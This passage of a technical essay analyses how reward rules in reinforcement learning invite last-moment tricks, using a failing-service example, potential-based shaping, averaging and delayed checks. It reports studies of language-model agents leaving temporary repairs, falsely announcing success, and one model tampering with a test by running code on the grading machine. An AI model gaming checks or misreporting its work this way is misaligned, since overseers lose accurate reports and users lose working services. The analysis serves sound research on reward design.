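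Such a rule rewards the highest state score reached during the episode, max g(s_t). It is path-based, but it favours temporary fixes more than a final-state reward does. In the example of the failing service, a patch at step 50 is worthless under a final-state reward. If one healthy step is enough, the same patch earns 0.95, as much as the patch at step 96 and more than a real repair. The agent no longer needs to know when the episode will end, and the patch doesn't have to last until then.

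There is still a reasonable case for the rule. Ringing a bell is an event, and a robot that has rung it has done the task whatever happens next. A robot may also have no way to signal that it has finished, so it would be harsh to fail it for continuing to move after a success. But when the task is to stack blocks or close a drawer, the result is supposed to last. Chu and colleagues also limit the opportunity for gaming. The agent can't see the success condition or the evaluator's verdict, was not trained on either, and is instructed to work until the task is done and to verify the result. The rule may overstate how many results lasted, but there is no sign that the agents exploited it.

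Tests of physical tasks can require more at little expense. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LabUtopia*, simulate robots in a chemistry laboratory and count a success only if the condition holds for two seconds after the robot has completed the last stage of the task. If the task is to open a cabinet, the door must stay open for two seconds after the robot lets go of the handle. The usual requirements therefore differ a good deal:

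| Test | When a success counts |
|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | At any step, even if the robot undoes it later |
| Original robot checkers in the audit | At the first successful step, which ends the episode |
| Checkers repaired by Song and colleagues | After one second of continuous success |
| Li and colleagues | After two seconds of continuous success once the robot has finished |
| Fu and colleagues | After 180 seconds without the agent, if the repair also survives a restart or a repeat of the fault |

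Waiting one or two seconds is enough to catch a falling stack, but it would not catch an upside-down brick or a computer repair that fails at the next restart.

### Repairs that do not hold

That last problem is common. In the *Incident-Arena* test of server repairs, Fu and colleagues ran ten language-model agents on 20 tasks, three times per task at every available level of reasoning effort, for a total of 3,000 trials. Each agent had an hour but could announce earlier that it had finished. The 180-second measurement began only with the next full cycle of simulated traffic, so that an agent could not improve its result by finishing at a quiet moment.

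An agent had to restore the service and pass safety checks on whether the repair would last, whether the agent had changed anything outside its remit, and whether the data was intact. A restart helps test whether a repair will last because it can reveal a failure that might otherwise take weeks to appear. For example, if an agent changes a setting only in a running program, the change disappears when the program restarts and reads its old configuration file. Of the six other tests on live systems that Fu and colleagues compare with their own, only InfraBench explicitly checks a repair again after a wait or a restart.

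The best configuration passed about 64 per cent of the time. Fu and colleagues classify 1,948 trials as failures, although their count of passes implies 1,861. In 782 of the 1,948, or 40 per cent, a change was in place when the agent said it had finished but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the fault. Checking only the settings at that moment would not have revealed the problem.

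A simpler test would not necessarily have passed all 782. Many failures had several causes, and in 756 trials the agent announced success while the service was still outside its permitted limits. When Fu and colleagues assigned each failure to a single class, taking the classes in a fixed order, repairs that did not last made up 18 to 33 per cent of each model's failures, with GPT-6 Astra lowest and Grok 4.7 highest.

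Fu and colleagues' results do not establish whether a final-state reward led to these temporary repairs, because they tested models that were already trained and did not compare models trained on a final check with models trained on a lasting one. An agent might leave a temporary repair because it has learned that nobody checks later. It might equally not know that a restart will undo its work, or forget to check. The agents could not see the grading checks in this test, so they could not target them directly.

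Much of what the agents did looks like poor judgement about when to stop. In 1,638 trials the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, usually starting within minutes, but 672 of these trials failed. In 340 of the failures, the service had not recovered when the agent finished. A backlog of work might still have been clearing, or records damaged by the fault might still have needed repair. In another 329, the agent failed a safety check, often because it kept changing settings after it had fixed the fault. Neither pattern suggests that the agent was trying to look good at the deadline. Across eight models, raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the pass rate only from 39 to 44 per cent.

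In a smaller experiment, the same team altered one task so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. The agent had to report whether it had resolved the fault. In 17 trials, it reported success 11 times and failure 6 times. According to the records, before each of the 11 false reports the agent had tested the database, and the test had worked because it happened to fall in the short interval before the fault returned. On the unaltered task, all 17 trials ended in a real repair and a correct report. The agent's evidence for its false reports therefore had the same weakness as a single final check, because it came from one test at a moment when the database happened to work.

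### Can a judge tell a deliberate patch from a mistake?

Fu and colleagues looked for deliberate cheating by having a language model read the record of each trial and give it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 put a trial in the "attempt" tier, which covers questionable behaviour such as searching for solution files, mostly without any effect on the result. A score of at least 0.85 put it in the "exploit" tier, which covers strategies aimed at passing the checks rather than making the intended repair, such as intentionally substituting a temporary recovery for a durable fix. A trial in the exploit tier that also passed counted as a successful exploit.

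GPT-6 Astra was the main judge, and three other models repeated the exercise. On the 2,272 trials that all four scored, they reached very different conclusions:

| Judge | Trials flagged in either tier | Trials in the exploit tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

Fu and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always choose the same category and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. It was 0.67 for the closest pair, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 0.12 for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The judges agreed more on how to rank the trials by suspiciousness. Opus 5.5 and Astra had a rank correlation of 0.85, so they put the trials in a similar order but used very different thresholds for the categories. The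 sample also has gaps because some judges refused to score certain trials, including Opus 5.5, which refused 696 of the 3,000.

Agents do sometimes attack a test on purpose. In an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 tampered with the test by running its own code on the grading machine, and it left evidence that was hard to misread. A temporary fix is harder to interpret because an honest mistake and a deliberate shortcut can produce exactly the same commands. By these judges' counts, between 0 and about 73 of the 2,272 trials fall in the exploit tier, which also includes strategies other than temporary fixes.

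## Does a reward at every step remove the incentive?

A single reward at the end of a long episode makes learning slow, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Whether these rewards weaken the agent's incentive to rely on a trick at the last step depends on their total. With the standard method, the agent cannot influence that total, so the incentive remains.

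### Why the extra rewards cancel

Badly chosen extra rewards can distract an agent from its task, for instance by paying it to go round in circles. To prevent this, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999 to calculate the extra rewards from a potential Φ(s), a function that gives each state a value. The value might be a rough estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

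F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape. The agent gains reward by climbing and loses it by descending, and no round trip leaves it with a profit.

In an episode of three steps, the extra rewards, with their discounts, are

(γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + (γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)) + (γ³Φ(s_3) − γ²Φ(s_2))

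The terms for s_1 and s_2 each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends are left:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The agent can't change the state it started in, so the potential of that state is fixed. If the other term, γ^T times the potential of the state at step T, is fixed too, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In a task without an end, this term shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In an episode that ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero.

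Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) show in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that the same cancellation works from any point in the episode. If the final potential is zero, shaping changes the return from step t onwards by −Φ(s_t). This amount depends on the agent's current state and not on what it does next, so in every state, shaping leaves the difference in value between any two actions unchanged.

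Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees that the best policy stays the best if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that there is much less theory on how much shaping speeds up learning.

### The trick survives

If the best policy under the original reward is a last-moment trick, it is still the best policy after correct shaping. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for a controller of the software around a language model, where the controller's reward depends only on the quality of the final state. Adding potentials that end at zero lowers every policy's expected return by the same constant.

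In the example of the failing service, suppose the agent receives the final-state reward with γ = 1, and the potential is the health of the service, except at step 100, where the potential is 0. A patch at step 96 then earns 1 immediately because health rises. At step 100 the agent loses that 1, because the potential falls to 0, and receives the final reward of 1. After the penalty of 0.05, the total is 0.95, the same as without shaping. The repair earns 1 at step 41, loses it at step 100 and still ends with 0.7.

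Shaping may also help the agent find the trick sooner. Without shaping, a restart earns nothing unless it falls within the last five steps. Shaping rewards every restart with 1 immediately, then takes that 1 away if the effect wears off before the end. The agent quickly learns that a restart raises health, and only has to learn when to use one. The repair, by contrast, earns no reward until 40 steps after it starts.

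With a better potential Φ, one that rose a little with each correct step of the repair, the agent would probably learn the repair before the patch. The patch would still earn more, so an agent that kept exploring would have a reason to switch once it found the patch. The theorem is about which policy is best, and training often stops before the agent has found that policy. Shaping has more influence when two policies are tied, as the patch and the repair are when effort carries no penalty. The two stay tied under shaping, but it can affect which one the agent learns.

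### The potential of the last state

The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which ignoring it changes the best policy. From a state with potential 0, an agent can take one of two exits, and either one ends the episode:

| | Reward | Potential | Reward with shaping | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
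| Left exit | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ | 900 |
| Right exit | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ | 109 |

The right exit is better, but shaping gives the left exit a higher reward whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.10). If both exits have a potential of zero, the rewards return to 0 and 100.

Grześ had earlier suggested a different remedy, giving no shaping reward on the final step. This doesn't work because the sum then ends one step sooner and leaves the term γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)). The agent's actions affect the second-to-last state just as they affect the last one.

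The condition also applies when a time limit ends the episode. The state the agent is in when time runs out needs a potential of zero, although the same state keeps its usual potential when the agent passes through it earlier. The exception is a limit that exists only for convenience in training. If the learner bootstraps at the cut-off, as Pardo and colleagues recommend in that case, its estimate of the later rewards already contains −Φ(s_T). The final state should then keep its usual potential, which cancels that term.

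When a task gives a reward only at a goal, setting the last potential to zero means that all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) therefore leave the final potential in place and train two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, so it explores in promising directions. The other receives the original rewards, and they keep its policy. They prove that this second learner converges to the best policy for the original task.

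This drawback matters for language models, which are often trained by comparing the total rewards of several attempts at the same problem. Correct shaping shifts all those totals equally, so it doesn't change the comparison. Shaping helps only if the training method uses the rewards of individual steps. *PGPO* (2026), a method for language-model agents that work over many turns, does this by estimating potentials from groups of attempts and turning the differences between successive potentials into a learning signal. It uses potential differences for credit assignment, whereas the classical theorem concerns fixed potentials added to the reward.

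### A final-state reward in instalments

Sometimes progress is the agent's only reward rather than an aid to learning another one. Rewarding the change in the state score g at every step, with γ = 1, is potential-based shaping with Φ = g and no correction at the end. These rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so the best policy for the service is again to wait and patch at step 96.

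An uncorrected potential can even introduce a last-moment trick into a task that had none. Suppose the original reward ignored the health of the service and only penalised effort, so the best policy was to do nothing. Adding health as a potential without the correction would make the patch at step 96 worth 0.95.

Many simulated robots learn to run from a reward for forward speed at each step. This looks like a reward for the way they run. But speed over one step is the change in position divided by the length of the step, so without discounting the speeds add up to

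(x_T − x_0) / Δ

where x is the robot's position and Δ is the length of a step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a robot that finishes 3 metres from where it started collects 300. It makes no difference whether it ran steadily or stood still for most of the episode and then covered the distance in a rush. The photo finish of the robot Hopper fits this, since a dive moves the final position forward. Hopper's bonus for staying upright works differently. It pays for every step spent upright, and nothing later cancels it.

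*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares these two kinds of reward for robot locomotion. The direct reward at each step is the current value of Φ, and the potential-based reward is the improvement in Φ. If Φ is the health of the service, the direct reward gives the repair a total of 60 and the patch at step 96 only 5, before penalties. The potential-based reward gives each of them 1. Both rewards use the same measurement and can give feedback at every step, but only the direct reward's total depends on the path.

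### Progress rewards with discounting

The cancellation is exact only if the shaping reward uses the same γ as the return. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states this requirement for process rewards (rewards for intermediate steps), along with the requirement that the potential be zero at the end. But a designer who wants to reward progress may well reward the agent with the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the training method discounts later rewards.

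A state in the middle of the episode then adds Φ(s_t) to the rewards when the agent arrives, with weight γ^(t−1), and subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves, with weight γ^t. What remains is (1 − γ)γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t). Over the whole episode, the return from the progress rewards is

γ^(T−1) Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) + (1 − γ) × (Φ(s_1) + γΦ(s_2) + … + γ^(T−2) Φ(s_(T−1)))

The weights on the states from s_1 to s_T sum to 1, so apart from the fixed starting value, this return is a weighted average of the potential over the episode. With γ = 1, all the weight is on the last state. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, the last state has 37 per cent of the weight and the 99 states before it share the other 63 per cent. Plain progress with discounting is therefore a path-based reward, even if the designer only meant to reward progress towards a good final state.

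In the service example, this is just enough to change the best policy:

| What the agent does | Final-state reward, γ = 0.99 | Plain progress in health, γ = 1 | Plain progress in health, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair from step 1 | 0.070 | 0.700 | 0.369 |
| Repair from step 60 | 0.204 | 0.700 | 0.204 |
| Patch at step 96 | 0.350 | 0.950 | 0.366 |

With discounted progress rewards, early repair scores highest, but only by 0.003, and a slightly larger penalty for repairing would erase that margin. Early repair scores much higher than late repair because the agent receives its reward when the service recovers, and discounting makes an earlier reward worth more.

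The γ in the correct formula removes this effect. If the service is healthy and stays healthy, the shaping reward for that step is γ − 1, or −0.01. These small penalties for staying in a high-potential state accumulate and, over time, cancel the advantage of having arrived early.

In longer episodes, the last state has very little weight in the discounted progress reward. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, its share is about 0.004 per cent. The result is still a strange average, because half the weight falls on the first 69 steps. Tricks and honest work late in the episode both have little effect on the total.

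Stronger discounting can also reward temporary fixes. With γ = 0.95, the agent gains 1 for a patch at step 1 and loses 1 when the service breaks again at step 6, but discounting reduces that loss to 0.77. After the penalty of 0.05, the agent has a net gain of about 0.18 and can repeat the process, which is one way faulty shaping leads to loops.

Rewards written by language models often have no such safeguard. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that its own generated rewards omit the discount correction, so they aren't guaranteed to preserve the original best policy. Giving a milestone bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which path earns the most reward. A bonus given at every step can encourage the agent to prolong the episode. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that systems that take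 rewards from a language model should either use potentials or justify not using them.

### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Wiewiora's result helps explain how shaping can change the speed of learning without changing which actions are best. Q-learning keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state. Wiewiora compared two Q-learners, one that receives shaping rewards and one that instead starts with its Q-values for each state raised by Φ(s). Given the same experience, the two make identical changes to their estimates. They also choose each action with the same probability under most rules for choosing actions, because those rules depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state.

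For Q-learning with a table of values, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as changing the starting estimates. A poor potential can slow learning because starting estimates strongly affect how an agent explores. Wiewiora cites earlier work on reaching a goal in deterministic environments, which found that if the starting values are too low, the time to reach the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values, that time is polynomial.

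*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that how well even a perfect potential works depends on the agent's starting Q-values. In one experiment, an agent on a 25 by 25 grid received the true value of each state as its potential. This is ideal guidance in principle, because the shaped reward is zero for every best action and negative for every other action. Yet when all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent still hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. Starting them at 0 worked quickly, but the agent took a long time to become stable. Starting them at 0.01 fixed that delay as well. The paper also shows that adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can have a similar effect to changing the starting Q-values, which is useful when a neural network makes those values hard to set.

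Müller and Kudenko also derive limits on the size of the potential. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, every other step earns 0 and the Q-values start at 0. Because the potential is zero in the final state, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for the step into the goal, leaving 1 − Φ(s). The potential must stay below 1, or the agent's first experience of the goal will discourage it from going there again. They conclude that shaping cannot create the incentive to end in a goal state, which must come from the original reward. By the same reasoning, it cannot create an incentive to look after the service before step 100.

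### Changing potentials and arbitrary advice

The early proofs assumed that a state's potential stays the same throughout training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) removed this restriction in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. The potential can change over time as long as the agent gives back the same amount on leaving a state as it received on arriving there. The terms then cancel as before, but shaping is no longer equivalent to a set of starting estimates.

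Potentials describe states, but people often find it easier to give advice about actions. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to convert such advice into potentials automatically in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. In one test, an agent had to reach the bottom right corner of a 20-by-20 grid, and the advice was to move right or down. When they rewarded the agent directly for following the advice, its performance got worse over time because it found a cycle that gave more reward than reaching the goal. Their method instead learns a second set of values from the advice with its sign reversed, and uses those values as the potential as they change. With this method, the agent learned much faster than it did without advice.

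They also claimed that the method preserves the best policy if all the potentials start at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found an error in this argument in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The term left over after the cancellation is the current potential, not the starting one, and by then it has moved away from zero. Since it differs between actions, it can change which action looks best. They derived a correction, but with it good advice no longer made learning faster. They instead proposed a simpler method that biases the agent towards the advice at the start of training and gradually reduces the bias to zero. In their experiments, it sped up learning when the advice was good and still reached the best policy when the advice was misleading.

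Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, pose a similar problem because the agent may neglect its task to pursue them. Forbes and colleagues' 2024 method lets the agent collect the bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting, at the last step. In two small grid environments, it kept the agent from settling on a worse policy.

It did less well in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are extremely rare and episodes are long. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it there, as well as a generalised version and the fading method of Behboudian and colleagues. None did better than an ordinary curiosity bonus without any guarantee. Their new method, ADOPS, did. It uses the agent's own estimates of future task rewards and bonuses, and adjusts a bonus only if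 the bonus would change which action is best. It can also use bonuses that no potential can express. This doesn't contradict the converse that Ng, Harada and Russell proved, because ADOPS relies on information about the task. Its guarantee holds for an ideal version that knows the true values instead of estimating them, as a real agent must.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

Potentials can also come from a model that interprets images. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), Müller and Kudenko trained simulated robot arms on seven tasks, such as opening a microwave or pressing a button. Their system shows pairs of images to a small vision-language model and asks which image in each pair is closer to the goal. A neural network learns a score from the answers, and the system uses this score, scaled to between 0 and 0.9, as the potential.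 In line with the theory, the last state has a potential of zero, and the potential's upper limit is below the goal reward of 1.

On images from the seven tasks, the models' answers were correct between 48 and 75 per cent of the time; always choosing the same position would score 49.5 per cent. In the four tasks that used the model Ovis2, it chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time. Shaping still improved on the original reward in all seven tasks, though only slightly in the two where the answers were no better than chance. In the button task, where 59 per cent of the answers were correct, the agent learned faster with shaping than with a detailed reward designed by people.

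For comparison, Müller and Kudenko added the learned score directly to the reward, without taking differences. In three of the five tasks where they describe this comparison in detail, adding the score directly interfered with learning a good policy. In another test, they replaced the model with a program whose answers had a fixed accuracy. When every answer was wrong, the agents with shaping still learned the original task, but more slowly than agents given mostly correct answers.

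The original reward in these experiments is path-based. It gives 1 for every step on which the object is in its goal position, and episodes have a fixed length of 280 or 500 steps, so the robot has an incentive to open the microwave early and leave it open. Shaping made the feedback more frequent and kept that incentive. If the original reward had depended only on whether the door was open at the last step, the same potential would have given equally frequent feedback, but a robot that opened the door just before the end would have received as much reward as one that opened it at the start.

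## Do time averages and better-timed checks deter the trick?

A time-averaged reward counts every step, so a brief improvement earns only a small part of it. A trick that raises the state score by m for k of the T steps adds mk/T to the average, and it pays only if

mk/T > c

Under a final-state reward the condition was m > c, so averaging divides the trick's value by T/k, which is 20 in the service example. The repair now earns 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and one five-step patch earns 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, the same as doing nothing. The last moment also becomes a bad time to patch, because a patch at step 98 can earn reward for only three steps.

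The agent now has a reason to repair early, since every step of delay loses 0.01. But the end of the episode still affects its choices. A repair that starts at step 31 produces 30 healthy steps, which only just covers the penalty of 0.3. If the agent discovers the fault after step 31, it has no reason to repair the service, whereas under the final-state reward a repair was worth 0.7 up to step 60.

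The condition also depends on whether the designer averages the penalties. Here the average covers only the state score, and the agent loses the full c each time. If the designer divides the penalties by T as well, the condition becomes mk > c, which the five-step patch meets easily. Twenty patches in a row would then score 0.99 and the repair 0.597. Averaging deters a trick only if the penalty is large compared with the trick's share of the episode.

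### Repeated patches

If one patch pays, the next one does too. Suppose the patch lasts ten steps instead of five. Each patch then earns 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, and ten in a row, starting at step 1, earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This beats the repair's 0.3. In general, patching for the whole episode earns

m − cT/k

Averaging therefore deters tricks that are brief or sacrifice a lot of reward. If a trick lasts or sacrifices little reward, averaging leads the agent to use it at the start of the episode, when it has the most time to raise the score.

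Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the patches do. If they restore the service, users get 100 healthy steps instead of 60, and the designer may be satisfied until the service fails at step 101. If they only make a monitor display good health, the average is still 1, but users get no working service. Averaging the monitor's readings over time doesn't make them more accurate.

The agent may also be able to patch the service while the repair is under way. Four ten-step patches cover the 40 steps before the repair takes effect, for a total of 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. Ten patches alone give the same total, because the repair subtracts 0.3 for 60 healthy steps and each patch subtracts 0.05 for ten, which is 0.005 per step in both cases. In a longer episode the repair would give the higher total, since its penalty applies only once.

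### Pass marks on the average

Designers often turn an average into a pass or a fail. Suppose the agent earns 1 if the service is healthy for at least 60 per cent of the episode and 0 otherwise. An agent that makes the repair passes and nets 0.7. An agent that uses five-step patches needs twelve of them to pass and nets 0.4. If the pass mark is 20 per cent, the patching agent needs only four patches and nets 0.8, which is more than it would get from the repair.

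A pass mark also changes the value of a single patch. With a pass mark of 65 per cent, the repair alone fails, but the repair plus one patch passes. That patch is worth 1 instead of 0.05, so the condition for using it is again roughly the same as under the final-state reward. An agent that is a few healthy steps short near the end has a strong incentive to get them by any means available, while an agent that has already passed can let the service fail without losing reward.

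### Tasks where only the end matters

In some tasks the intermediate states have no value, and a time average would penalise disruption that the task requires. Physicists who steer a quantum system towards a target state usually want only the final state. *Taming quantum systems* (2025), a tutorial, gives no reward until the last step, when it scores fidelity, a measure of how closely the final state matches the target. It contrasts this with an established method that keeps the system in its lowest-energy state throughout. The learning agent can let the system leave that state along the way.

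In *A Reinforcement Learning approach for Quantum State Engineering*, Mackeprang, Dasari and Wrachtrup (2019) trained an agent to entangle two nuclear spins through a sequence of measurements. The agent earned 10 when the fidelity exceeded 0.99 and lost 1 for each earlier step, regardless of the fidelity at that step. A sequence that moved away from the target before reaching it therefore earned as much as a steady approach of the same length. A reward for average fidelity would have favoured the steady approach.

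Disruption is harder to judge when it affects users. Suppose a service runs at a health of 0.8, and a full upgrade takes it offline for 20 steps but raises its health to 1 afterwards. Over 100 steps, the upgrade gives an average of 0.8, the same as leaving the service alone. The average is right to count the outage, since users suffer it, but it leaves out the upgrade's benefit after those 100 steps.

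Control theory has a standard way to combine the two kinds of score, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls the Bolza form. It adds a terminal cost for the final state to a running cost that accumulates throughout the motion. In the service example, if the final state counts for a share p of the score and the average for the rest, the repair scores 0.3 + 0.4p and the five-step patch at step 96 scores 0.95p. The repair therefore scores higher when p is below about 0.55.

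### Episodes of varying length

If T is fixed, the sum of the state scores is T times their mean, so both rank episodes in the same order. If the agent can influence when the episode ends, the rankings can differ. Suppose the service is fully healthy for ten steps, after which the agent can stop or run it at half health for another 90. Stopping gives a mean of 1 and a sum of 10. Continuing gives a mean of 0.55 and a sum of 55. Choosing the mean or the sum therefore determines whether the agent gains by stopping early or by continuing, which can create new exploits.

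Discounting adds a further complication, as Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) show in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their example has two ordinary states and an exit. Moving from the first state to the second costs 1. From the second, the agent can pay another 1 to leave, or go back to the first and receive a reward of γ. With γ = 0.99, each round trip loses 0.01. Here is how three scores compare the two policies:

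| Score | Leave at once | Go round for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −2 | Falls without limit |
| Mean reward per step | −1 | −0.005 |
| Discounted return | −1.99 | −1 |

Leaving scores higher under the sum, while going round scores higher under the mean and the discounted return. Raising γ doesn't help, because the reward for going back rises with it. Yin, Wen and colleagues propose giving the terminal state its own adjustable value. In this example, any value above 1/γ, or about 1.01, makes leaving the better choice.

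### Checking at a random, held or later moment

Averaging requires a measurement at every step, which may take a lot of resources. A designer can instead keep a single check and change when it happens or how long it lasts. In the table below, w is the number of steps the service must stay healthy under a hold requirement, and d is the delay between the agent's last action and a later check. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.

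| What counts | When a trick pays | Five-step patches earn | The repair earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | m > c | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| The average | mk/T > c | 0 | 0.3 |
| One random step, unknown to the agent | mk/T > c | 0 on average | 0.3 on average |
| The worst of the last 20 steps | m > c⌈w/k⌉ | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The worst of the last 31 steps | m > c⌈w/k⌉ | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| The state 10 steps after the agent stops | m > c and k > d | −0.05 | 0.7 |

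**A random step.** Scoring one step chosen uniformly at random gives the same expected reward as averaging over all the steps, so it creates the same incentive with a hundredth of the measurements. But the reward varies more between episodes. After a repair, the average is always 0.6, while the random check gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, a standard deviation of 0.49. Estimating the 0.6 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 96 episodes.

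The agent must also be unable to predict the check. Suppose a signal, such as a burst of test traffic, comes just before the check with probability q. An agent that never repairs and patches only when it sees the signal earns 0.95q. An agent that repairs at once and uses the signal only during the first 40 steps earns 0.3 + 0.38q, so skipping the repair earns more when q exceeds about 0.53.

A fixed final check can work well when the agent doesn't time its behaviour to it. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) tests robots that push or lift a cube to a goal. Its main measure is success at the end of the episode, because the cube is unlikely to be in place then unless the robot has kept it there for some time. Reaching the goal at some point in the episode is much weaker evidence, since a pushed cube can pass through the goal by accident. The reasoning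 for the final check fails if the robot has learned to reach the goal just before it.

A hold requirement, under which the service must stay healthy for w steps, amounts to scoring the worst state in that window. The one-second rule in the repaired robot checkers works this way. A patch shorter than the window is useless by itself, but an agent that is still active can renew it. Four five-step patches cover a window of 20 steps and earn 0.8, which is still more than the repair earns. The repair earns more only when the window exceeds 30 steps. The agent then has to start the repair by step 30, but has no reason to start any earlier.

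A long window also penalises agents for random failures. If a properly repaired service has a 1 per cent chance of failing briefly at each step, it has only about a 73 per cent chance of getting through 31 steps without a failure. Such failures would lower the expected time average by only 0.01.

**A later check.** Once the agent has stopped, it can't renew a patch, so a ten-step delay before the check is more effective against short patches than a 20-step hold while the agent is still working. A delay also gives credit for good work that takes time. A repair that starts at step 65 takes effect at step 105, too late for a check at step 100 but in time for one at step 110. The 180-second observation period used by Fu and colleagues combines a delay with an extended measurement. An agent could still get round a delay by leaving a script that restarts the service every five steps, which is in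 effect a patch with a very large k.

### Ending the episode at random

A designer can also make the end of the episode unpredictable, but the choice of probabilities matters. Suppose the final state counts and the episode ends at a step drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. If the episode is still running at step 51, it must end within the next 50 steps, so a five-step patch has a 10 per cent chance of covering the end, twice the penalty of 0.05. At step 91 the chance is 50 per cent. The last-moment incentive returns gradually because fewer possible end steps remain as the episode continues.

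If an episode has the same probability of ending at every step, waiting gives the agent no information about how much longer it will last. If this probability is 1 − γ, the episode is still running at step t with probability γ^(t−1), so each reward counts in expectation for as much as it would under discounting. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) set out this equivalence in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* and note that it can fail if the agent's actions affect when the episode ends. They also mention that in basketball, a shot from beyond half court is the best choice only in the final seconds. If the game had the same probability of ending at every moment, players would not know when they were in the final seconds.

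Random stopping turns even a final-state reward into a weighted average over the path, with more weight on early steps:

(1 − γ) × [g(s_1) + γ g(s_2) + γ² g(s_3) + …]

A patch is now worthwhile if m(1 − γ^k) > c. With γ = 0.99, the typical episode length is again 100 steps, and the results are close to those of the plain average. A five-step patch has a benefit of 0.049, just below c, while a ten-step patch has a benefit of 0.096, which exceeds c. The agent can still patch repeatedly and has only lost the ability to save the patch for the end.

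### Adding an estimate of what comes next

All these rules leave out whatever happens after the last measurement. Partial-episode bootstrapping, the remedy that Pardo and colleagues used for their hopping robot, fills the gap with an estimate. Many learning methods maintain such an estimate v̂(s), the expected return from state s onwards. After each step the learner adjusts it towards a target:

y = r + γ v̂(s′)

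where r is the reward and s′ the next state. If the episode really ends, for instance because the robot has fallen, nothing follows and the target is just r. Pardo and colleagues argue that when a time limit introduced for training cuts the episode short, the learner should keep the second term. The environment still resets, but the agent learns as if it had continued.

This removes the incentive in the Last Moment problem. With γ = 0.99, an agent stuck in the trap loses 1 at every step, which gives that state a value of −100. A jump on the last step before the time limit then has a target of 1 − 99 = −98, so staying put is better at every step.

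Besides keeping Hopper going for a million steps, the correction helped in a task where a simulated ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, long enough to reach about one target, but the agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets over 1,000 steps than the standard agent. In the two-goal grid, where one goal is worth 50 and the other 20, the agent with bootstrapping learned to head for the larger goal even from squares more than three steps away.

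But the estimate must be right, and a last-moment trick may inflate it. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every healthy step, with γ = 0.99, and the estimate uses only the current health of the service. The learner has found from repaired services that a healthy service has a value of about 100. A patch at step 96 then earns about 5 for the healthy steps and almost another 100 for later healthy steps that will never happen. Bootstrapping has in effect brought back a very large final-state reward.

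An agent would normally correct such an error after seeing patched services fail, but one that patches only just before the time limit never sees what happens next. Pardo and colleagues warn that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions and recommend varying the starting states widely. For the service, the designer could start some episodes from a recently patched state, vary the time limit, and base the estimate partly on the time since the last restart. Without information of this kind, the agent can't learn to distinguish a patched service from a repaired one, however much experience it gets.

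### Tasks without an end

Average-reward learning goes further and removes the end from the objective altogether. The agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future:

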